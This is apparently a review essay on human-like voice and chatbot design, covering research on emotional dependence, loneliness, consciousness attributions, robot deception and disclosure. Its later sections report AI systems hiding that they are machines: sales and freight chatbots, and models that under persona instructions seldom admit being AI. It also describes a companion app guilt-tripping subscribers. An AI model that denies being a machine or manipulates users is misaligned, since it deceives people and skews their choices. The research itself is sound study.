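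However, starting scores can't account for changes in people's lives during the trial. A person whose partner moves out in the second week, for example, may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. To find out whether long use does harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

The trial has other limitations. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished it. If the people who dropped out of the text group differed from those who dropped out of the voice groups, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. The platform could not stop people assigned to a voice from typing, which would have reduced the difference between the voice and text groups. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after a week, so they missed any change in the first few days.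 Loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly over the month, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the season could have been the cause.

The random assignment gives solid evidence that people spent more time with the voices than with text. Speaking may simply take longer than typing and reading, but that can't explain why they also spent about half a minute a day more with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. The extra time is useful to a company that wants people to use its product, but it is much less clear whether it helped the users.

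### What ChatGPT's own records add

A trial that tells people to talk for five minutes a day can't show what they would do on their own initiative, so Phang and colleagues also examined records of ordinary ChatGPT use. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model read the conversations and mark emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most of these cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This difference doesn't establish that speaking to a device makes people emotional. In the trial, where the researchers decided who would speak and who would type, they found no clear evidence that the speakers' conversations were more emotional. The chatbot itself gave emotional cues more often in text than in either voice.

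Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. This is the most likely explanation, but the trial may also have understated the effects of voice. Its participants were paid to talk, often about a topic and in a voice they hadn't chosen. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that emotional use is mostly voluntary and that assigning it probably weakens it.

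Heavy users had more emotional conversations in both the usage records and the trial. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 of the heaviest users of the voice mode. Most of them almost never showed a given cue, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations.

An average effect near zero in the trial is good evidence that a voice has little effect on most people, but it could hide a larger effect on a few. If a voice raised emotional dependence by one point in one user out of 50 and had no effect on the others, the average would rise by 0.02, which a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect. One in 50 ChatGPT users would still be millions of people.

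Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. For most, emotional cues stayed about as common or became rarer, and for a few they became more common. Fading novelty could explain the decline. The increase could reflect growing attachment or events in the users' lives, which the records don't cover.

In a survey of 4,076 users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to, and were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Users who called it a friend had more affectionate conversations with it. The survey probably missed many of the people who used voice the most, because it appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

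Among trial participants who could choose their own topics, those with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions, which was one of the clearer differences between the voices. A friendly voice may change which questions a device has to answer, as well as how often users accept the answers. But neither the trial nor the records measured whether people followed right and wrong answers, so it is still unknown whether people were more or less careful about what the voice told them after a month of use.

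### Preferences that shift

The four questionnaires may also have missed a change in where people would turn for support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same 981 people would rather discuss personal matters with a person or an AI. Over the 28 days, preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations had been personal.

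In the first version of the trial's results, personal conversations were associated with slightly less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. The two findings are compatible, because someone can start to prefer a chatbot for certain subjects without feeling that they need it. Whether this shift is bad for them depends on who else they have to talk to and whether they start seeing those people less.

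Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments that help explain why trials and usage records give different results. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's.

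If the same is true of voice, a trial that assigns voices at random will underestimate how much people benefit from a voice they picked themselves, and may also underestimate the risks of attachment. Even so, five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a person. A company that offers only an AI on its support line may therefore change what its customers ask for later.

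### Other trials and longer studies

Unlike Fang and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano included a group that didn't use a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat by text with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group did report a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

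Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on differences within the chatbot group. People who began with a stronger wish for company anthropomorphised Replika more (*ρ* = 0.40, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one), but lonelier people did not. Those who anthropomorphised it more also said it had affected their relationships more (*ρ* = 0.52), usually for the better.

The first of these results fits the part of Epley and colleagues' theory about wanting company. The second is harder to interpret. People who anthropomorphised the chatbot more did not score differently on a separate questionnaire about their social health, so they may have believed in a benefit that wasn't there. Similarly, word-game players who attributed more of a mind to the games reported more effect on their relationships (*ρ* = 0.33), so some people may just give high answers to questions of this kind.

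UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study that randomly assigned 296 students in their first term at university to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. So a device's friendly manner may make a conversation pleasant without giving a lonely person what they would get from talking with another person. The study used text, and a chatbot that spoke might have done better or worse.

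404 Media reports that the same laboratory also ran a year-long study, without random assignment, that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months. People who used chatbots more were slightly lonelier later, and lonelier people went on to use chatbots slightly more. The two effects were about the same size. This suggests that both explanations for the heavy users in Fang and colleagues' trial are partly right, although something else in people's lives could explain each link.

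*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, of whom 439 answered again about a year later. People who kept using it for companionship had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't answer again, but this relies on assumptions about who dropped out. They counted the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having no companionship use, and got consistent results when they left those people out.

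These longer studies cover chatbots in general, mostly those that use text. A rare long study of a talking device, *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), followed one adult with Down syndrome who used Amazon's assistant at home for nine months. Over time, this user had to repeat commands less often and found ways of speaking that worked. Unprompted reminders from the device were especially useful. But Alexa was poor at recognising atypical speech and at keeping track of a conversation or its context.

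One person's experience can't show how common any of this is. It does show that a user can become better at getting what they want from a device, a benefit that questionnaires about loneliness would miss. This user also learned the device's limits through use and adapted to them, which is the reverse of the usual worry about human-like devices.

The trial by Fang and colleagues is a poor guide to how children who are still learning what machines are, or older people who live alone and talk to a speaker for hours, would fare. Its participants had an average age of 40, and nearly half had full-time jobs. Children and isolated older people could respond quite differently to the same voice.

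### Enjoyment and perceived risk

A talking device in the home has a microphone and sends recordings to a company, so it can also expose people to risks that build up unnoticed. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published in October 2026, Andrew Chen and colleagues at the University of Kansas surveyed 277 people who used voice assistants. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to give it up.

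Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, with little direct connection. Perceived risk also fell faster as people felt more comfortable. Chen suggests that people can't easily judge the technology behind the voice, so they go by how comfortable they feel. If he is right, a warning that "this is only a machine" might do little to make users more careful, because it wouldn't affect their enjoyment.

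The survey can't establish this, because it questioned people only once. The analysis used structural equation modelling, which tests how well a proposed chain of causes fits the data, but other chains may fit just as well. People who don't worry about security may enjoy their assistant more, and may then describe it in more human terms because they enjoy it. People who are optimistic about technology would also probably answer all the questions favourably.

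The survey also covered only current users, so it left out anyone who had already unplugged their speaker because of security worries. It did not examine whether the real risk is higher than users think, so their lower perception of risk may not be an error. A user who worried too much at first might now have a more accurate view.

In Voorveld and Araujo's experiment, by contrast, a smart speaker made people worry more about security than text did. But the participants imagined a single encounter, while Chen's respondents already used voice assistants. Perhaps a voice in the room makes people uneasy until they get used to it. To test this, researchers could give households the same speaker with either a plain or a human-like voice, and record over several months how many people in each group change the privacy settings or mute the microphone.

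### Whether rudeness to devices carries over to people

Many people are ruder to devices than to each other. They give orders without "please", interrupt, and sometimes swear. In 2017 journalists found that Alexa, Siri and other assistants gave coy or submissive answers to insults and sexual remarks. Since most of these assistants had female voices, critics feared that users would learn to treat women the same way.

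Lima and Morisseau (2025) reviewed this concern in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* and found little evidence for it. Even the size of the problem is uncertain, because companies don't publish users' conversations. Researchers have mostly written the insults themselves to see how assistants answer, or asked people to judge written exchanges. Neither method shows how often users insult a device or what they mean by it.

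One study, by De Angeli and Brahnam, did examine real conversations with an early chatbot called Jabberwacky. Insults and sexual comments were far more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between people. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that "users were aware their words were harmless". On that reading, people had a separate script for machines, much as Gambino and colleagues propose, which should be less likely to affect how they treat others. Lima and Morisseau point out that this separation may have weakened since then, because people now message friends and chatbots in windows that look almost the same.

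They also cite a study by Strait and colleagues, who found that people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive in their other tweets. Strait and colleagues thought a general tendency to be antisocial, whomever or whatever the person is addressing, was a more likely explanation than a habit spreading from robots to people.

Companies have responded by making assistants more assertive. In March 2024, for example, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released a feature that lets Alexa explain why an insult is sexist. Lima and Morisseau warn that users may resent being lectured by a smart speaker and become ruder. Their evidence is indirect here too, since it comes from general research on how people react to being controlled and from a study of how Chinese students responded to positive portrayals of gender. But they also see a risk in leaving an insult unanswered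 when other people are listening, because silence can suggest that such language is acceptable.

There is some experimental evidence of carry-over, but it concerns human-likeness, not rudeness. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2023 experiment by Kim and McGill in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers. If that result holds up, a human-like device could affect how people treat each other even when they are polite to the device. But the participants saw only a single video, and what people say they would accept may differ from how they behave.

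Carry-over might also change how people talk without making them unkind. Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, reports on a paper by Ozturkcan and colleagues, who argue that customers who often deal with AI agents will drop their quirks and speak in ways that machines handle well. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test anyone. The user in the Alexa study learned to speak in ways the device could handle, but nobody recorded whether this affected conversations with other people.

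Lima and Morisseau recommend following people over time to see whether aggression towards assistants later appears in their dealings with others. A stricter test would randomly give half of a group of households a speaker that responds only to polite requests, and the other half one that accepts bare commands. After several months, everyone would phone a human operator about a routine matter, and listeners who didn't know which speaker each caller had would rate how polite the caller was.

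## Whether users credit talking devices with feelings, and whether that is deception

De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that people who insulted a chatbot knew their words were harmless. In surveys, however, large majorities rate chatbots as conscious. If they mean this literally, many hold a belief for which most experts see little or no evidence, and human-like cues may have helped persuade them. Estimates of how common this belief is depend heavily on how researchers ask about it.

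### Two questions about one chatbot

Before their trust-game experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied 1,100 people in ten countries. Each person chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language about everyday subjects. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human traits. Participants then rated it on five-point scales and described in their own words what had made them feel they were or weren't talking to a human.

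| Trait | Rated the chatbot as having it | Mentioned it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | Under 0.5% |

At most five people mentioned consciousness unprompted. People wrote instead about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a chatbot seems human because of how it writes and responds, not because people imagine a sentient being. They add that people may get the idea of consciousness from the rating scale used to ask about it.

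The table gives a reason for caution about this conclusion. Few people mentioned intelligence either, but that doesn't mean they thought the chatbot was stupid. The open questions asked which signs had made the chatbot seem human or not, and consciousness is something people infer from such signs. People who never wrote about consciousness may still have believed the chatbot was conscious, although they evidently weren't thinking about it.

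The ratings are also hard to interpret because "conscious" can mean awake or paying attention, and a chatbot that gives relevant replies does seem attentive. This would explain why a human name, an emoji and a warmer manner did not raise the consciousness ratings in the later experiment, since every version was equally responsive.

Instead of using questionnaires, researchers could study what people say to a device for signs that they believe it has feelings. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between users and assistants, found that counting words for mental states was barely better than guessing at identifying messages that credited the assistant with a mind. Most of those messages asked for the assistant's view. But people can also ask "What do you think?" just to request an answer, so even a perfect count of such messages wouldn't reveal what users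 believe.

### How much feeling people attribute

In 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could be conscious, and two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it. In a University of Waterloo announcement, Colombatto said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality."

A follow-up suggests that this is too strong. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 American adults rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A majority, 57%, again chose a number above 1, but half of all participants answered 6 or lower. Someone who answers 3 counts towards the majority, though they may only mean that they can't rule out consciousness.

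The same people gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as memory and planning, but only 12 for states such as happiness and fear. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar split among 529 people. They rated ChatGPT's thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of all of these except robots. News stories that described such models in human terms did not change the ratings.

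However, Americans may not be representative of people in other countries. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

It is unclear whether using these systems leads people to see more feeling in them. In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. In the follow-up, use of "social AI" such as Replika was associated with higher ratings, but use of ordinary chatbots was not. This may be because people who already suspect that machines have feelings seek out machine companions. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading just three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute greater mental abilities to it.

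Longer exposure had no such effect on average in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026). In this experiment, 46 people talked for 15 minutes to a Replika character called Jackie, after reading that it had either a "deep mind and emotion" or neither. They rated AI's capacity for feeling at 2.3 out of 7 before the conversation and Jackie's at 2.3 afterwards. Those told that Jackie had a deep mind and emotion gave slightly higher ratings than the others, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

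### Feelings, intelligence and advice

Critics often expect people who credit a device with feelings to rely on it too much. Colombatto and colleagues tested this with 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. People answered, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

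People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (*r* = 0.25), but they were not more likely to take its advice (*r* = −0.10). People took its advice more often if they rated its intelligence highly and slightly less often if they credited it with more feelings, perhaps because they expected an emotional machine to be volatile or biased.

The link with intelligence is the more worrying one, because participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. The advice was about as accurate as they were, at roughly 62%, so about half of the advice that contradicted them must have been right. They switched their answers 58% of the time when the advice contradicted them, but their overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points. These averages imply that they switched about 60% of the time when the contradicting advice was right and about 57% of the time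 when it was wrong.

A cue that makes a device seem clever may therefore cause more over-reliance than one that makes it seem to have feelings. The recorded announcements in the self-driving car Iris are a likely example, since people rated the car's mental abilities higher although it drove no better. But Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs and did not change them, so something else, such as general enthusiasm for technology, could explain why some people both rated ChatGPT as intelligent and followed its advice. Their task was also purely factual, and someone who wants advice about a divorce may care much more whether the adviser can feel anything.

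### What a voice adds

Most of this evidence comes from text. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites three studies for the claim that synthetic speech makes a system seem more like a person than text does, even when users know it is artificial. In the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, users found the engaging voice more empathetic. People who believed the chatbot shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it, though either could have caused the other.

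People don't credit a device with every mental ability just because it has a voice. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people see more agency, meaning the capacity to plan and act, in systems like ChatGPT than in Alexa. They generally see very little capacity for experience in language models, but slightly more in Replika, which is designed to be emotionally expressive.

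What a device says about itself may matter more. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports a survey in which a chatbot seemed more conscious when it expressed its own emotions than when it recognised the user's. Reflecting on its own thinking also strongly increased the impression of consciousness, while displaying knowledge reduced it. The survey was small and its participants were Korean, as *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out. The same cue also made a chatbot seem more conscious to some participants and less conscious to others, according to *AI models as consciousness attributors*.

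If the average pattern holds for speech, designers could keep much of the benefit of an emotional manner without suggesting that the device has feelings. For example, a device could say "You sound upset", which can be true and shows that it has registered the user's mood, without adding "I'm upset too", which only makes a claim about the device.

### When a cue counts as deception

In 2021 the computer scientists Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argued that social robots can deceive people even if nobody intends them to. They look at the person who ends up with a false belief, not at what the maker wanted. Applied to talking devices, their argument has three premises:

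1. Anything that leads a person to a false belief deceives that person, whether or not anyone meant it to.
2. Human-like cues lead some users to believe that a device has feelings or understanding.
3. The device has neither.

Animals offer some support for the first premise, since a harmless fly that looks like a wasp deceives birds without intending to. The Sharkeys think such deception becomes wrong when it does harm, for instance when a family leaves a frail parent in the care of a machine that only appears to understand what the parent needs. On this view, a company can't excuse itself by saying it never meant anyone to take the apology seriously.

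John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes about robots, argued in 2020 that three kinds of robot deception should be distinguished: deception about the outside world, deception about the robot's inner states, and concealment of abilities it has. The examples in the table apply his distinctions to a smart speaker.

| What the deception concerns | Example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The speaker recommends a product by inventing good reviews | Judge it as one would judge a person's lie |
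| The device's feelings | It says "I'm sorry" and feels nothing | Not really deception |
| Abilities the device conceals | Its light goes off, but it keeps recording | A form of betrayal, and the most distinctive danger |

Danaher bases his view of feelings on the premise that we can judge anyone's inner life only by how they behave. We accept a friend's apology, for example, without inspecting the friend's brain. If a robot consistently behaves as a sorry person would, he argues, we have no further fact that could show it is deceiving us.

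Many people will reject that premise, since we also know that our friends have bodies and brains like ours. But even someone who accepts it should doubt the smart speaker's apology, because the speaker doesn't back it with the behaviour that Danaher's own test requires for sincerity. It may mishear the same command ten times and apologise identically each time, whereas a person who is sorry tries not to repeat the mistake.

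Danaher's argument about concealment is more persuasive. People tell an interviewer more when they think no human is listening, and users who enjoy their voice assistant consider it less of a security risk. A warm voice may therefore help a company hide what a device records, even if every user knows the device feels nothing.

### Fiction, toys and half-belief

An obvious objection to the second premise is that people cry at films and children comfort their dolls, yet we don't usually say that the film-maker or the toymaker has deceived them. A user who says Alexa is "in a mood today" may be playing in the same way.

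Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that someone might express by saying that a chatbot is conscious. Some people only imagine that it is, to make the conversation more enjoyable. Some say it because it seems to be the expected survey answer, or to show loyalty to other users. Others assume it as a precaution, because they would rather be needlessly considerate than risk being cruel to a machine with feelings. The list continues with beliefs of varying strength and ends with delusions. Researchers can't distinguish these attitudes with a survey that asks people to choose a number.

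The comparison with fiction works well for companion characters that users have invented themselves, but less well for general-purpose devices. A film has a beginning and an end, and viewers know that the actor isn't really dying. But a smart speaker apologises, reports the weather and explains how much paracetamol to take in the same voice, with nothing to show that the user should not take the apology literally.

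Companies can also exploit the unclear boundary between pretence and deception. The makers of Replika advertise an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but state elsewhere on their website that it is not sentient. Peters calls this strategic pretence. A customer who reads only the advertisement has not agreed to pretend that Replika has feelings.

Some people, including young children and people with dementia, cannot easily keep up the pretence. Peters also describes a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of talking to a chatbot. He had offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would save the planet, which makes little sense unless he thought it could understand him. Cases like this are rare, but because they happen, an average rating of 12 out of 100 for feelings doesn't establish that the cues are safe for everyone.

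A related reply uses the mindlessness explanation from the 1990s. If people are polite to computers without thinking, their politeness isn't evidence of a false belief. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review in which users consistently attributed intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none. Users may also have a practical reason to do this. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* observes that treating ChatGPT as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals is a good way to predict what it will write, much as a chess player might say that the computer "wants" the centre.

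If deception requires a false belief, this reply is right about many users, but they can still be harmed. Suppose a companion app says "I'll be lonely without you" whenever someone tries to cancel. A subscriber may know this is untrue, feel guilty anyway, and pay for another month. The company has manipulated this subscriber without deceiving them. Peters notes that people may hold an implicit attitude, visible in such guilt, that contradicts what they sincerely say. Studies of attributed consciousness have so far relied on what people say, so they would not detect this attitude.

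### If the question is open

The remaining premise, that devices have no feelings, seemed beyond dispute when voice assistants chose from a list of recorded phrases, but language models have made it more controversial. *Is AI Conscious?* (ScienceAlert, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious. The philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the idea of conscious chatbots, according to *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026).

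Specialists are divided as well. According to global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. After other researchers reported a similar arrangement inside a language model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) agreed that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but stressed key differences, including in its sense of self. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes surveys of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults. Respondents mostly thought it unlikely that AI has subjective experience now, but more likely than not that some AI will have it by 2100. In a draft book called *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that no one, including the experts, knows whether AI is or will be conscious.

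If Schwitzgebel is right, no one has established that talking devices lack feelings. A company that programs a device to say "I have no feelings" is then presenting an opinion as a fact, even though the statement is probably true of today's devices.

This doesn't make "I'm sorry" any more honest. Even someone who agrees with Dawkins has no reason to think that a smart speaker regrets mishearing a song title, because if a language model does have some kind of experience, a particular sentence may not report it. An older voice assistant gives a stock phrase when a command fails. A language model has learned from human writing that an apology belongs at this point, and it would produce one whether or not anything in it resembled regret.

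For routine errors, a designer can avoid the problem with a message such as "That didn't work. Please say it again," which makes no claim about feelings. If a user asks the device whether it feels anything, "probably not, though experts disagree" would be closer to the evidence than a confident yes or no. The device can still say with confidence that it is a machine, since nobody disputes that.

### Reactions that fit what the device is

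Schwitzgebel has proposed a design rule that applies to users' emotions as well as their beliefs. Under this rule, an AI system should draw emotional reactions from people that suit the system's actual moral status. A thing has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, as a dog's do.

The rule assumes that people decide how to treat others largely by how they feel about them, and often ignore what they would say on reflection. People may therefore give up time, money or sleep for a device that has no interests but draws strong sympathy. They might also mistreat a future system that did have interests, without thinking about it, if the system seemed mechanical.

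The rule covers the subscriber who knows that the app isn't lonely but pays anyway. Under the rule, the app's message is wrong because the guilt is misplaced, whatever the subscriber believes. The rule still permits much human-like design, such as a clear, pleasant voice that reads out a recipe, because it doesn't make anyone feel that they owe it something.

One objection is that users may still benefit from feeling more warmly toward a device than it deserves. Peters cites research in which people who saw Replika as more conscious also reported more benefit to their relationships, and Banks and Li suggest that it may be better to leave people unsure whether a companion has a mind than to keep insisting that it doesn't. The evidence is weak because it comes mostly from people's own reports. In a randomized study by Guingrich and Graziano, Replika did no better than word games. A strong benefit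 to lonely people would be a reason to relax the rule, but only if research showed that the benefit depends on attributing feelings to the device, and not just on having someone or something to talk to.

The harder problem is that the rule requires designers to know a system's moral status. That is easy for a kitchen timer, but for a voice assistant running on a recent language model, it depends on a question that Schwitzgebel says nobody can answer. Companies still have to choose a manner for their devices, and their choices affect what users think. Sandle reports, for example, that Anthropic is introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models. These could be a sensible precaution under uncertainty, but they also suggest to users that a model may be someone who can be abused. Peters points out that a company can also gain commercially from looking ethically prepared. A user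 who hears a device end an abusive conversation cannot tell how much the company was motivated by caution and how much by commercial gain.

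## Telling users that they are talking to a machine: tests and laws

The owner of a smart speaker knows that it is a machine, but someone who answers the phone may not know that the caller is one. Google made this a public issue in May 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of its Duplex software phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. According to Inquirer Technology's *Human-sounding Google Assistant sparks ethics questions* (2018), the staff evidently didn't realise that the caller was a program.

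Google's engineers compared the "ums" and "uhs" in Duplex's speech to the sounds people make while they gather their thoughts. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, quoted in Fortune (2018), thought Google had added them to deceive the person on the other end of the call, and called the audience's cheers "horrifying". Within days Google replied that it was designing the feature with "disclosure built-in".

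By late June, Duplex calls had a new opening: "Hi, I'm calling to make a reservation. I'm Google's automated booking service" (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, adds that the program would also tell people it was recording the call, and that human operators would stand by. The voice stayed much the same, and as testing went on, Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* still described it as a perfect imitation of a person, including the hesitations.

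The person who asked Duplex to book a table knew it was a machine and benefited from the call. Only the receptionist, who had not chosen to use Duplex, could be misled. Being wrong about who is booking a table does little harm in itself, but a receptionist who knows that the caller is a program can keep the questions simple and decide what to say on a recorded line.

### What disclosure costs a seller

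Google risked little by disclosing that its caller was a machine, because a restaurant wants the booking whoever makes it. Disclosure is riskier for a company that phones people to sell them something. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, tested the effect of disclosure in a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. They randomly assigned each customer to a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot, and both followed a tightly structured script. Of the customers called by the chatbot, some learned at the start that it was a machine, some learned later, and some never learned.

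The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. For every 10 sales an inexperienced worker made, the undisclosed chatbot would make about 40 and the disclosed one about 8.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended their calls sooner, and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. *Machines vs. Humans* attributes this to a prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. That conclusion seems hasty, because if "competent" means that the chatbot sold as much as a good salesperson, this benefited the company and gave customers no reason to reward it. Customers might also reason that a company can have a machine phone thousands of people cheaply, so the call is poor evidence that anyone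 thought the offer suited them.

Like overall compliance, the sales figures can't show whether disclosure made customers' decisions better or worse, because nobody recorded which customers would have gained from buying. Disclosure may have kept some people from a bad purchase and others from a good one.

The seller's incentive to hide the chatbot is much clearer. Luo's university announced the research under the headline *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*. A company that discloses voluntarily could lose most of its telephone sales to a competitor that doesn't, which is a strong argument for requiring both to disclose.

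Luo and colleagues found that sellers lost fewer sales when the disclosure came later in the call. This helps the seller, but the information is less useful to a customer who has already warmed to the offer, and almost useless to one who has already agreed. The loss was also smaller among customers with experience of AI. Far more people have such experience now, so the same disclosure might lose a seller fewer sales today.

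### Hesitations after disclosure

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) report a later field experiment that combined disclosure with the hesitations that had caused the dispute over Duplex. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers to ask whether they could take a particular load, and each driver was randomly assigned to one of six versions of the call.

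In the plain version, the chatbot said hello and introduced itself as "the dispatcher". The disclosed version added one sentence in which the chatbot called itself the company's AI customer service. Other versions added scripted interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", fillers such as "that, uh…", or both. The table uses figures from Xu and colleagues' online appendix and shows changes in percentage points from the plain, undisclosed call. Roughly 85% of drivers responded to that call.

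| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, no hesitations | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Undisclosed, with interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Disclosed, with interjections and fillers | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

In Xu and colleagues' study, disclosure lowered response by 5.5 points among calls with hesitations, roughly half the drop among calls without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that human-like speech can offset the effect of disclosure. Overall it did, because the disclosed call with hesitations did about as well as the undisclosed call without them.

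Disclosure did not reduce the number of drivers interested in the load, whereas Luo and colleagues found that it made sales collapse. Drivers on a freight platform are looking for work, and the chatbot told them that a person would discuss the price later, so they may have cared less about who was calling. The drivers who dropped out when they heard "AI" may also have been the ones least likely to want the load.

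Comparing the two disclosed calls is the best way to see what disclosure does to the listener. The chatbot had just told all these drivers that it was AI, but adding hesitations still raised response by about 13 points and interest by about 14. The "uh" before a city's name contained no information about the load.

Some drivers may have missed the disclosure, which was short and came just before the chatbot called itself the dispatcher. Xu and colleagues' published scripts and results don't include a check of what drivers believed. Still, enough drivers noticed the disclosure to lower the response rate, and the result agrees with the 1990s experiments, whose participants also knew they were dealing with a machine.

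The platform has since adopted the hesitations, although it is doubtful that they helped the drivers. More drivers may have found a load, but *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports that drivers also told the more human-like chatbot more about themselves. In the sample calls, it asked them to confirm that their truck was empty before anyone had named a price, and a dispatcher who knows that a truck is empty can bargain harder.

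Telling people that they are talking to a machine changes some behaviour, but not always in the same way. PsyPost reports a study in which people told a chatbot more about themselves when the researchers introduced it as human. Lucas and colleagues found the opposite with their on-screen interviewer. Crolic and colleagues lowered customers' expectations by warning them about what the chatbot could do, which the statement "I am an AI" does not include.

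### Whether systems say what they are when asked

A person who suspects that they are talking to a machine can ask, but this only works if the machine answers truthfully. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Southampton and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published an experiment on this in *Disclosure By Design*.

The researchers wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?" and "Am I speaking with an AI or a human?", and put them in text to six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek's Chat V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI. Before each question, they gave the model one of 35 background instructions like those a company writes when setting up a product. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI in speech,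 using six synthetic voices to ask the questions, which raised the number of cases per model to 42,000.

GPT-4o then sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human judges on 99% of a sample of 200. Only a clear statement that the speaker was artificial counted as disclosure. Outright claims to be human counted as failures, as did evasive replies such as "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything".

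| Background instruction | How often the models disclosed in text |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, though EVI did so much less |
| Be a named person of a given age | Under half the time in most models |
| Be that person and never break character | Less often still |
| Be that person and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% of the time in every model |

GPT-4o disclosed consistently more often in speech than in text, while for EVI the difference varied with the instruction. A company therefore can't assume that a chatbot it has tested in text will answer the same way over the telephone.

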